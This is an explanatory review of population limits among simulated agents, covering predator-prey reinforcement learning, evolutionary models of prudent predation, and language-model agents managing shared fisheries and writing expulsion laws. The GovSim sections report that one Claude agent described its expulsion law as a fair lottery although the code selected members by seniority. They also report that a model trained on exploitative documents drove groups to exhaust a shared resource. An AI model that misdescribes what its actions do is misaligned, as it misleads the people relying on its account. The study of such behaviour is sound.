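In the 2017 orchard, every tagged agent came back after 25 steps, so the group always had twelve members. If agents can breed and starve, their numbers depend on the harvest, and a group that looks after its resource may end up with more mouths to feed. Such a population can stop growing in three ways:

- Starvation after overshoot: the population outgrows its food, and many members die.
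- Removal by rivals: agents kill, evict or disable one another, as when tagging thinned out the orchard's harvesters.
- Reproductive restraint: agents that could afford offspring have fewer or none.

A graph of population size can look much the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires looking at what the agents do.

### Learning predators and the Lotka-Volterra cycle

In *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017) put 10,000 learning predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares. The predators earned rewards for catching prey in groups and starved after about 100 steps without food. The prey multiplied at a fixed rate and did not learn. As the predators learned to hunt, the two populations settled into regular cycles of growth and decline, a quarter of a cycle apart.

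Ecologists have described such cycles since the 1920s with the Lotka-Volterra equations. For x prey and y predators, these are

dx/dt = bx − kxy

dy/dt = exy − my

Prey breed at rate b, and predators catch them at rate kxy, which depends on how often the two meet. These meetings also add predators at rate exy, and predators die at rate m. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply and reduce the prey until predators starve and the prey recover.

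The populations balance at m/e prey and b/k predators. The values Yang and colleagues fitted to their simulation put this balance at about 1,640 prey and 17,900 predators. After they raised the prey's birth rate from 0.006 to 0.01, the fitted values put it at about 1,270 prey and 24,100 predators. Faster breeding by the prey therefore supported more predators but did not increase the number of prey.

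These equations have no term for restraint. When prey are scarce, a predator catches fewer only because it meets fewer. The simulated predators couldn't limit their births either, because the simulation added offspring automatically, at random positions. The cycles are therefore evidence that the predators outgrew their food supply and then starved.

Learning did matter. When Yang and colleagues moved predators trained at the lower birth rate into the faster-breeding world and switched off their learning, the predators died out while the prey multiplied. They starved surrounded by food because they could no longer form hunting groups among so many prey, so what they lacked was hunting skill. (The study's largest run, with two million predators, kept their number fixed and has no bearing on the cycles.)

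Yamada, Shawe-Taylor and Fountas (2020), in *Evolution of a Complex Predator-Prey Ecosystem…*, let the prey learn too. In one version, animals could mate when they were close together, so an agent could avoid breeding by keeping its distance. But a parent received 4 points for each offspring, while a predator received 1 for each catch, so the reward favoured breeding. The simulation also added one predator and one prey at every step to prevent extinction.

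### Numbers that follow returns

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that higher incomes lead to larger populations. *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) built this link into training. Its agents play copies of the same game on separate islands, and each agent belongs to a species whose members share one neural network. After each episode, a larger share of each species moves to the islands where its members earned the most on average.

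Suppose a species has half its members on each of two islands, where they average 20 and 10 points. The method raises the first island's weight and lowers the second's by

rate × 0.5 × 0.5 × (20 − 10)

At a rate of 0.1, each weight changes by 0.25, and the first island's share rises from 50 to 62 per cent. The actual rates were far lower, and an extra term kept some members on the poorer islands.

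Crowding helped the agents find richer food sites that they would have missed alone. In one game, young clams swim until they choose a place to settle permanently. They then collect food, but get none if their shell touches another clam's. The richer sites lie more than ten steps away. A lone learner always settled at once, because each extra step of swimming meant less food. On crowded islands, the agents had to spread out, and some reached the richer sites. These agents still swam there when the researchers tested them alone. Training in groups fixed at 32, about the size the best islands had reached, also worked, but less consistently.

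In a second game, agents benefited from eating only one of two types of shrub. Four species with separate networks earned more per agent than a single species, because different species could specialise. Both set-ups reached the same population size on their best islands.

The total number of agents never changed, so Leibo and colleagues describe their method as a model of migration. No agent chose whether to have offspring, and neither game tested whether agents would deplete a stock. In a commons, this rule would make conservation harder to sustain. Suppose ten careful agents share an orchard that yields 200 apples an episode, while agents elsewhere average 10 each. The careful agents get 20 each, which attracts newcomers until twenty agents get 10 each or the extra harvesting ruins the orchard.

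### Foragers that evolve in a commons

*Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) adapts the 2017 orchard for agents that evolve. The agents receive no reward. Each inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network, and networks that lead to more offspring become more common. The map has 80,000 squares and never resets during a run of a million steps, so each generation lives with what earlier ones left.

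An agent's energy can't exceed 3 units. It falls by 0.025 per step and rises by 1 with each item of food. An agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for 140 steps automatically produces an offspring on its own square. It dies after 200 steps without energy or at the age of 650 steps, so it can have at most four offspring.

Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. In one of the two surviving runs, population and food rose and fell in linked cycles. The growing population used up most of the food early on. Some agents then began to stay near patches and eat only occasionally, while others travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they came across. In the other surviving run, the agents stripped the map of patches, and almost all travelled in straight lines.

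That population could live on a stripped map because food also grew at random. Each empty square had a 0.00005 chance of growing food per step, or about four items per step over the whole map. An agent needed 0.025 items per step to maintain its energy, so random growth alone could feed up to about 160 agents. Such a population would have died out in the 2017 orchard, where emptied patches never recovered.

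Hamon and colleagues looked for sustainable foraging by testing 50 agents from the end of the first run, each alone on small maps. In each 20-step period, they measured how often an agent ate when it had food in view. Nine of the 50 ate less readily where food was plentiful than where it was scarce. The researchers concluded that these agents had come to leave food alone so that it could spread.

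The agents lost little through this restraint. One item every 40 steps keeps an agent's energy steady, so eating more often gains it almost nothing when food is all around. An agent that ate only what it needed would eat in about half the periods when food was always in view, and in nearly all of them when it seldom saw any. The test could therefore have selected agents that were simply full.

When Hamon and colleagues allowed reproduction in these tests, the agents ate more as newcomers appeared, then slowed down again and spread out. The researchers suggest that agents might eat less because this helps their offspring, who are born beside them, but left this to future work. Reproduction was automatic, so an agent could limit its offspring only by letting its energy run low.

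### Larger worlds with a choice to reproduce

In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025), simulated agents can choose to reproduce once they have gathered enough resources. The child appears directly behind its parent and receives part of the parent's store. Agents can also kill others in front of them and eat what the victims were carrying. Populations exceeded 60,000, and again the agents evolved without rewards.

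In one run on a beach, agents without a compass multiplied in the water, but some strayed inland and died. Their bodies held biomass that other agents needed to reproduce, and few could fetch it and return to the water. The population dwindled, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps, although the total biomass had not changed. In a similar run, agents with a compass evolved to collect biomass from the land, and their population stayed largely stable for two million steps. Extinction was rarer in larger worlds.

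Killing doesn't seem to have kept these populations stable. On an ocean map, agents that could see had larger and steadier populations than blind ones. They attacked less often, though about three-quarters of their attacks killed. They also found food more efficiently, which could explain the difference in populations. Bejjani and colleagues tracked population, movement, feeding and attacks, so we can't tell from these measures whether any agent that was able to reproduce chose not to.

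A 2026 master's thesis still leaves that question open. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, Palak (2026) trained wolves and sheep to balance food and water. In a 10,000-step run, wolves, sheep and grass rose and fell together, and both species survived. Most animals had few or no offspring, but this doesn't imply restraint, because they could die of hunger, thirst or old age, and sheep could be eaten. Animals with hand-coded behaviour kept the ecosystem going about as well as the trained ones, which suggests that this kind of coexistence doesn't depend on learning.

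According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), learning by predators tends to stabilise simulated ecosystems, while learning by prey often makes populations fluctuate and sometimes collapse. Stability can therefore depend on which species learns, even if no animal limits its breeding.

### Why prudence is hard to evolve

Biologists have debated since the 1960s whether predators evolve to spare their prey. *Evolution of prudent predation in complex food webs* (Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg, 2022) traces the idea to the ecologist Lawrence Slobodkin, who called such predators prudent. John Maynard Smith and Montgomery Slatkin objected that prudence would require selection between groups, which they thought unlikely to be strong enough.

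A model by Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam (2017), in *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection*, shows the difficulty. Its consumers live on squares that hold food. At each step, a consumer exhausts its square and dies with probability v, or dies for internal reasons with probability q. It spreads to available food squares at a rate p. If everyone mixes freely, the population balances when the share of squares with food but no consumer is

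(v + q)/p

A mutant spreads if it can survive on a smaller share of available squares than existing consumers leave. With v = 0.05 and q = 0, consumers that breed at p = 0.25 leave 20 per cent of squares available. A mutant with p = 0.5 needs only 10 per cent, so it multiplies until only 10 per cent remain available and the slower breeders die out. A still faster breeder can then replace it. Selection favours consumers that can survive on the most depleted resource, even though this eventually endangers them all.

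### How living near relatives can help

Prudence can spread if prudent individuals mostly share their food with other prudent ones. Suppose one patch has 80 prudent and 20 greedy animals, and another has 20 prudent and 80 greedy. In the well-kept first patch, prudent animals leave 2 offspring each and greedy ones 2.5. In the overused second patch, prudent animals leave 0.4 each and greedy ones 0.5. Greedy animals leave more offspring in both patches, but the next generation has 168 prudent animals and 90 greedy ones, so the prudent share rises from 50 to 65 per cent.

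This advantage depends on how the animals disperse. If offspring mix evenly across patches, prudent and greedy animals face the same conditions, and the greedy ones leave more offspring. If the patches stay closed, greedy animals gradually take over each one. Prudence lasts only if greedy animals ruin their patches and die out, and descendants of prudent animals then resettle those patches.

This happened in the spatial version of the 2017 model. When consumers could spread only to nearby squares and had no internal cause of death, they evolved to breed more slowly than they could have, even though breeding carried no penalty in itself. Their faster-breeding neighbours did well at first but left their descendants in depleted areas. When offspring could travel far relative to the size of the map, selection favoured faster breeding and longer lives until the consumers used up all the food and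 died out. For example, consumers with a dispersal range of 3 squares always died out on a 250-by-250 grid but always survived on a 750-by-750 one.

When lifespan could evolve as well, consumers limited their numbers mostly by dying earlier rather than by breeding more slowly. In one typical case, they bred at the maximum rate but evolved an 18 per cent chance of dying at each step, so their lifespan without starvation averaged about 5 steps. Werfel and colleagues found that shorter lives evolved under nearly all the variations they tried.

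Restraint can also depend on crowding. *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication* (Werfel and Bar-Yam, 2004) describes an earlier spatial model in which predators evolved to limit their reproduction in response to a signal of overcrowding.

Gutiérrez Al-Khudhairy and Rossberg think spatial models undermine the old dismissal of prudence, but note that those with one predator and one prey species predict violent local booms and crashes that ecologists rarely see. In their own model, predators eat several species. Overly aggressive predators wipe out their best prey and survive on poorer prey until another change in the community kills them off. Prudence evolves there as a lower rate of attack on prey, which is closer to a fisher's restraint than to having fewer offspring.

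Animals might also hold back from breeding because rivals would punish them. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* argues that such threats can favour restraint if dominant animals are good enough at disrupting their subordinates' breeding. But *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* found no evidence of this in banded mongooses. Dominant females limited breeding by driving out breeding subordinates, but subordinates didn't hold back beforehand to avoid eviction. Holding back offered little protection, because females that weren't pregnant were often driven out too, and pregnant females could usually return if they aborted their litters.

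### Would a selfish learner want offspring?

None of these studies shows reward-driven learners limiting their own reproduction. Births were automatic in Yang and colleagues' simulation, and Yamada and colleagues rewarded agents for breeding. The clearest cases of reproductive restraint come from models in which selection changes inherited traits and no individual learns from reward.

Selection and learning also give agents different reasons to breed. Selection favours individuals that leave more descendants, so restraint persists only under special conditions. A learner rewarded only for its own harvest has no such incentive to breed. If having a child uses energy and the child competes for nearby food, the learner may do best to have none, however plentiful the food. A low birth rate would then result from the reward the designer chose, and the population could die out.

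If learners have different reward functions or policies and pass them on to their offspring, selection acts on the population again. Agents that don't breed leave no successors, so those that happen to value offspring take over, and the population faces the same problem as Slobodkin's predators.

To test for restraint, researchers could reward agents for both food and surviving offspring, and let them choose when to reproduce. They could then compare agents with the same energy in crowded and uncrowded areas, with offspring born either nearby or at random places on the map. If agents had fewer offspring in crowded areas only when those offspring would be born nearby, they would probably be protecting the food their own families depend on. If birthplace made no difference, they might simply be avoiding having offspring that were likely to starve.

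## Do language-model agents save a commons, and do they cut their own numbers?

Groups of language models sometimes save a commons, but whether they do depends on the model, its instructions and the rules of the game. In a 2026 experiment with a lake that could not feed everyone, agents proposed many laws to expel members but voted down nearly all of these proposals.

Unlike the learners in earlier sections, a language model has learned from a vast amount of text before the experiment begins, and in most of the studies below, playing the game doesn't change it. Each agent reads a prompt describing the rules and recent events, reasons in words and names a catch. Nobody writes its strategy, but the text it learned from may include accounts of overfished lakes and tit-for-tat. So if an agent limits its catch, we can't conclude that it discovered restraint by trial and error. *Learning Robust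 Social Strategies with Large Language Models* deals with a similar problem by removing the name "prisoner's dilemma" from the game and relabelling the moves A and B.

### GovSim in 2024

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, each in groups of five copies. Besides the fishery, they used a pasture, where shepherds decide how many sheep to graze, and a river, where factory owners decide how much to pollute. All three use the same arithmetic. After each month's harvest, the agents learn what everyone took and then talk.

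The resource lasted all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, 47 per cent with Claude 3 Opus and 40 per cent with GPT-4-turbo. Most of the weaker models emptied it within the first month or two. GPT-4o agents each harvested an average of 66 units out of a possible 120. Bharadwaj and colleagues' Kant-Q agents reached 120 in the fishery, but only after a million steps of training in the game.

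When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four best models, overuse rose by about 22 per cent. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit that the resource could sustain. They were much worse at finding one without a group, and in a separate test of this, no model chose a sustainable harvest more than about 30 per cent of the time.

The researchers also prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, by adding a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the simulation filled in the correct amount, so agents didn't have to calculate it. The experiment can't separate the effect of being given that number from the effect of the moral prompt.

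Cooperation was fragile even with GPT-4o. In another test, four agents had three months to settle on a norm before a fifth joined them, instructed to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent and the average harvest from 66 to 35 units. In one of the better runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

### How newer models do

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran eight newer models on the same lake and added a rule that an agent starves if it can't obtain 7 units of fish in a round. The lake lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent alive in 29 of 40 runs, and nobody starved in 21 of those 29. This looks better than the 2024 results, though those averaged three scenarios and had no starvation rule.

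Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 agents failed in opposite ways. The Haiku groups destroyed the lake in fewer than three rounds on average. The Mistral groups never caught more than a full lake could replace, so their lake stayed full, but on average fewer than two of the five agents survived and the rest starved. GPT-5.4 Mini groups kept all five members alive in every run.

How a model reasons can matter as much as which model it is. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Qwen3.5-35B different instructions for reasoning and did not let them communicate. Across the three GovSim scenarios, agents that simply reasoned about the situation and acted kept the resource going for an average of 27 per cent of the 12 rounds. Agents given the researchers' own instructions kept it going for 85 per cent.

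Under those instructions, each agent must work out whether one agent's harvest leaves less for the others and, if so, how to divide the resource. Each agent can identify its own share by its label, from A0 to A4. Identical models tend to choose the same division, so they don't need to discuss it. The method supplies more of the solution than the shared clock did in the earlier fishery, because it includes explicit instructions for a resource that agents must split.

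Three methods that asked agents to predict one another were much less reliable, keeping the resource going for 16 to 47 per cent of the rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. Even an accurate prediction may therefore lead the group to the equilibrium in which everyone takes everything.

Reinforcement learning can also make language models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, several models that initially tended to cooperate became greedy in three two-player games when each learned from its own reward. Advantage Alignment, the method described earlier, prevented this. Neither result comes from a commons, but the first suggests that a language model that limits its harvest may stop doing so if it is rewarded only for what it harvests itself.

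In the commons game of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents also adapt by punishing one another, voting on norms, and copying the strategies of peers who earn more. Punishment and copying led several models to cooperate.

### Bosses, kings and bad neighbours

In the studies so far, all the agents had equal power. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, changed this in a game where four agents draw on a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round up to that limit. A "boss" has the same maximum harvest as the others but moves last, after seeing what they took. A "king" also moves last and may take everything that remains. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, out of five runs per cell:

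| Model | Equal agents | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The equal groups had an easier problem than GovSim's fishers. An agent earns 1 point for every 3 dollars it takes and 0.25 points for every dollar left in the pool, so taking 3 dollars brings an immediate net gain of only 0.25 points.

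The same payoffs suggest that greed didn't serve the kings' own interest, unless the others were about to ruin the pool anyway. Suppose the other three take 15 dollars each from a full pool, leaving 75. A king who also takes 15 earns 5 points for the harvest and 15 for the remaining 60 dollars. The pool then refills, so the king can earn 240 points over 12 rounds. A king who takes all 75 dollars earns 25 points and ends the game.

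Relationships stated in the prompt also affect the outcome. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents how they regarded, trusted or influenced one another. Groups with all-positive relations generally managed the lake better than groups with all-negative ones. But compared with prompts that didn't mention relations, positive relations improved the results of some models and worsened those of others.

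One agent with harmful training can be enough to ruin a shared resource. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents about why people use AI. Some copies were trained on documents in which users mostly wanted to exploit others, and some on documents in which users mostly wanted to help. Placing one copy trained on the exploitative users among four ordinary agents caused all 15 groups to exhaust a shared resource early. With one copy trained on the helpful users instead, 14 of 15 groups kept the resource going. The training changed behaviour well outside its subject, since the documents were about chatbot users.

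Scarcity alone can have the same effect. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of one model share an energy reserve that regrows like a fish stock. Each must keep its own electricity supply going and can't talk to the others or see what they withdraw. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when it could regrow fast enough to meet demand, but drew it down too far when demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that level.

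The agents could have cut their demand instead. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 would preserve the reserve. As a group, the models withdrew like users who care less about the future, but this doesn't show that any agent discounted later rounds. The agents couldn't observe one another, so misjudging the total demand could also explain their withdrawals.

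### Five agents who write their own laws

Rehm's main experiment, GovSim-SelfGovern, lets the agents respond to scarcity together by passing laws. After each harvest the five agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between members and a common treasury, or expel members. The simulation tests each proposal on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair. The agents then see a one-sentence summary of each law with its immediate effects, and vote. A law that wins a majority runs every round until the agents repeal it.

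Rehm used three versions of the lake. The table shows how often a group reached the end without anyone starving, out of 40 runs in each condition:

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents' need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the second version, careful agents can save enough of the early surplus to cover the later shortfall. In the third, the lake eventually yields exactly enough for four agents, so five can't all survive without resources from elsewhere. Laws seemed to help on the plentiful lake, but the improvement isn't statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Laws made almost no difference in the other two versions.

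An expelled member doesn't count as having starved, so a group can succeed by this measure with very few members left. This happened in the only success on the harshest lake, where a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed a law that expelled four of the five members, including itself. The agent described the selection as a fair lottery, but the law's code chose members by how long they had belonged to the group. The law passed by three votes to two, and all three votes in favour came from agents it expelled. It left one agent on a lake that could feed four when full.

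### Why expulsion failed at the vote

Agents rarely named anyone in an expulsion law. They wrote a general rule, such as removing the newest members, and the trial run revealed whom it would remove. If the rule applied only in a future crisis, the trial run removed nobody and the ballot named no victim. These figures cover 2,171 proposals on all three lakes:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
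|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Expulsion, victim named | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Expulsion, deferred | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-preservation explains only part of this. On the harshest lake, agents voted for their own expulsion 6 per cent of the time, but agents the law would have spared voted for it only 18 per cent of the time. Many of the laws were also drastic. Of the 118 laws there that named members to expel, 91 would have expelled at least two at once, although expelling one would have been enough while the lake was full.

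To test the effect of the ballot itself, Rehm took a real law that expelled any agent unable to meet its needs once the stock fell below a threshold. With a high threshold, the expulsion happened immediately and the ballot named the victim. With a low one, it would happen only if the stock later collapsed. Approval was 8 per cent in the first case and 55 per cent in the second. A follow-up varied the timing and the naming separately:

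| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate expulsion | 15% | 9% |
| Deferred expulsion | 55% | 33% |

The timing of an expulsion therefore mattered more than whether the victim was named. Naming the victim cut approval of a deferred expulsion from 54 to 15 per cent when the voter was the victim, but only from 56 to 51 per cent when it was someone else. Voters could have worked out who was at risk even without the name, because the ballot listed each agent's recent catch.

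Rehm checked whether voters had missed the deferred expulsion. Two-thirds mentioned it in their reasons. Showing them the full program raised this to 80 per cent and lowered approval, but the gap between deferred and immediate expulsion remained.

Some of that gap in approval may be sensible, because a deferred law might never expel anyone, so voting for it does less expected harm. In the main experiment, a removal followed 28 of the 31 laws that passed with a named victim, but only 24 of the 66 that passed with a deferred expulsion.

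Rehm also asked agents to vote on a simpler law that removed one named member, with different notes added to the prompt. With no note, 34 per cent of agents on the harshest lake accepted their own removal. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91 per cent, and one telling agents to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5 per cent. The first note also endorsed expulsion and promised a reward through the group's survival, so it did more than appeal to duty. Still, with a swing this large, it is hard to say the models have a settled willingness to sacrifice themselves.

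### Longer reasoning or a full treasury

Two changes raised success on the harshest lake from one run in 40 (2.5 per cent) to eleven (27.5 per cent). One let the models reason for longer before proposing and voting. The models then passed 62 per cent of all proposals, up from 24 per cent, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership.

The second started the group with 100 units in the treasury, which the agents still had to pass laws to distribute. Ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, and proposals to expel anyone became rare. The lake falls 7 units short each round, so 100 units can cover the gap for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game lasts. No one therefore had to leave, as long as the agents looked after the lake and shared the reserve.

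Groups that reached the final round also differed in size, averaging 4.3 members with the treasury and 2.2 with longer reasoning. The latter was about the same as in groups without laws, which had shrunk through starvation. Longer reasoning therefore made success without starvation more likely, but the surviving groups were still only about half as large as the lake could support.

Removing the vote was less effective. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, every proposed expulsion took effect, but only 15 per cent of runs succeeded. The sole ruler also passed far fewer laws than groups with longer reasoning, which may have contributed to the low success rate. Removing members early seemed to help too. All seven runs that first removed a member in the opening three rounds succeeded, compared with one of six that waited until at least round 6. However, healthier groups may have found it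 easier to act early.

Rehm tested two models from each of four developers: Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5), OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini), Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash) and Mistral (Large 3 and Small 4). Stronger models have since appeared and might vote differently, especially because longer reasoning changed the results so much. With longer reasoning, though, Qwen 3.5 Flash groups did worse on the harshest lake, lasting fewer than three rounds on average instead of more than ten.

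### A vote and a beam

Expulsion in GovSim-SelfGovern and tagging in the 2017 orchard both reduce the number of harvesters. An orchard agent can tag a rival without anyone's consent and without knowing that the orchard is overcrowded. The law-writing agents in GovSim-SelfGovern could calculate how many members the lake would feed and write a program to reach that number, but they usually couldn't get a majority to approve it.

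Tagging and expulsion also differ in their consequences for the removed agent. A tagged agent returns after 25 steps, so the same twelve agents can share the time out of play. Expulsion can last for the rest of the game, as it did under the law that removed four members, so a voter has much more to lose. A law that rested one member each round and brought it back the next would be closer to tagging. The program interface lets laws restore members as well as remove them, so future experiments could offer agents such a rota and test whether they still refuse to reduce their numbers when nobody has to leave for good.
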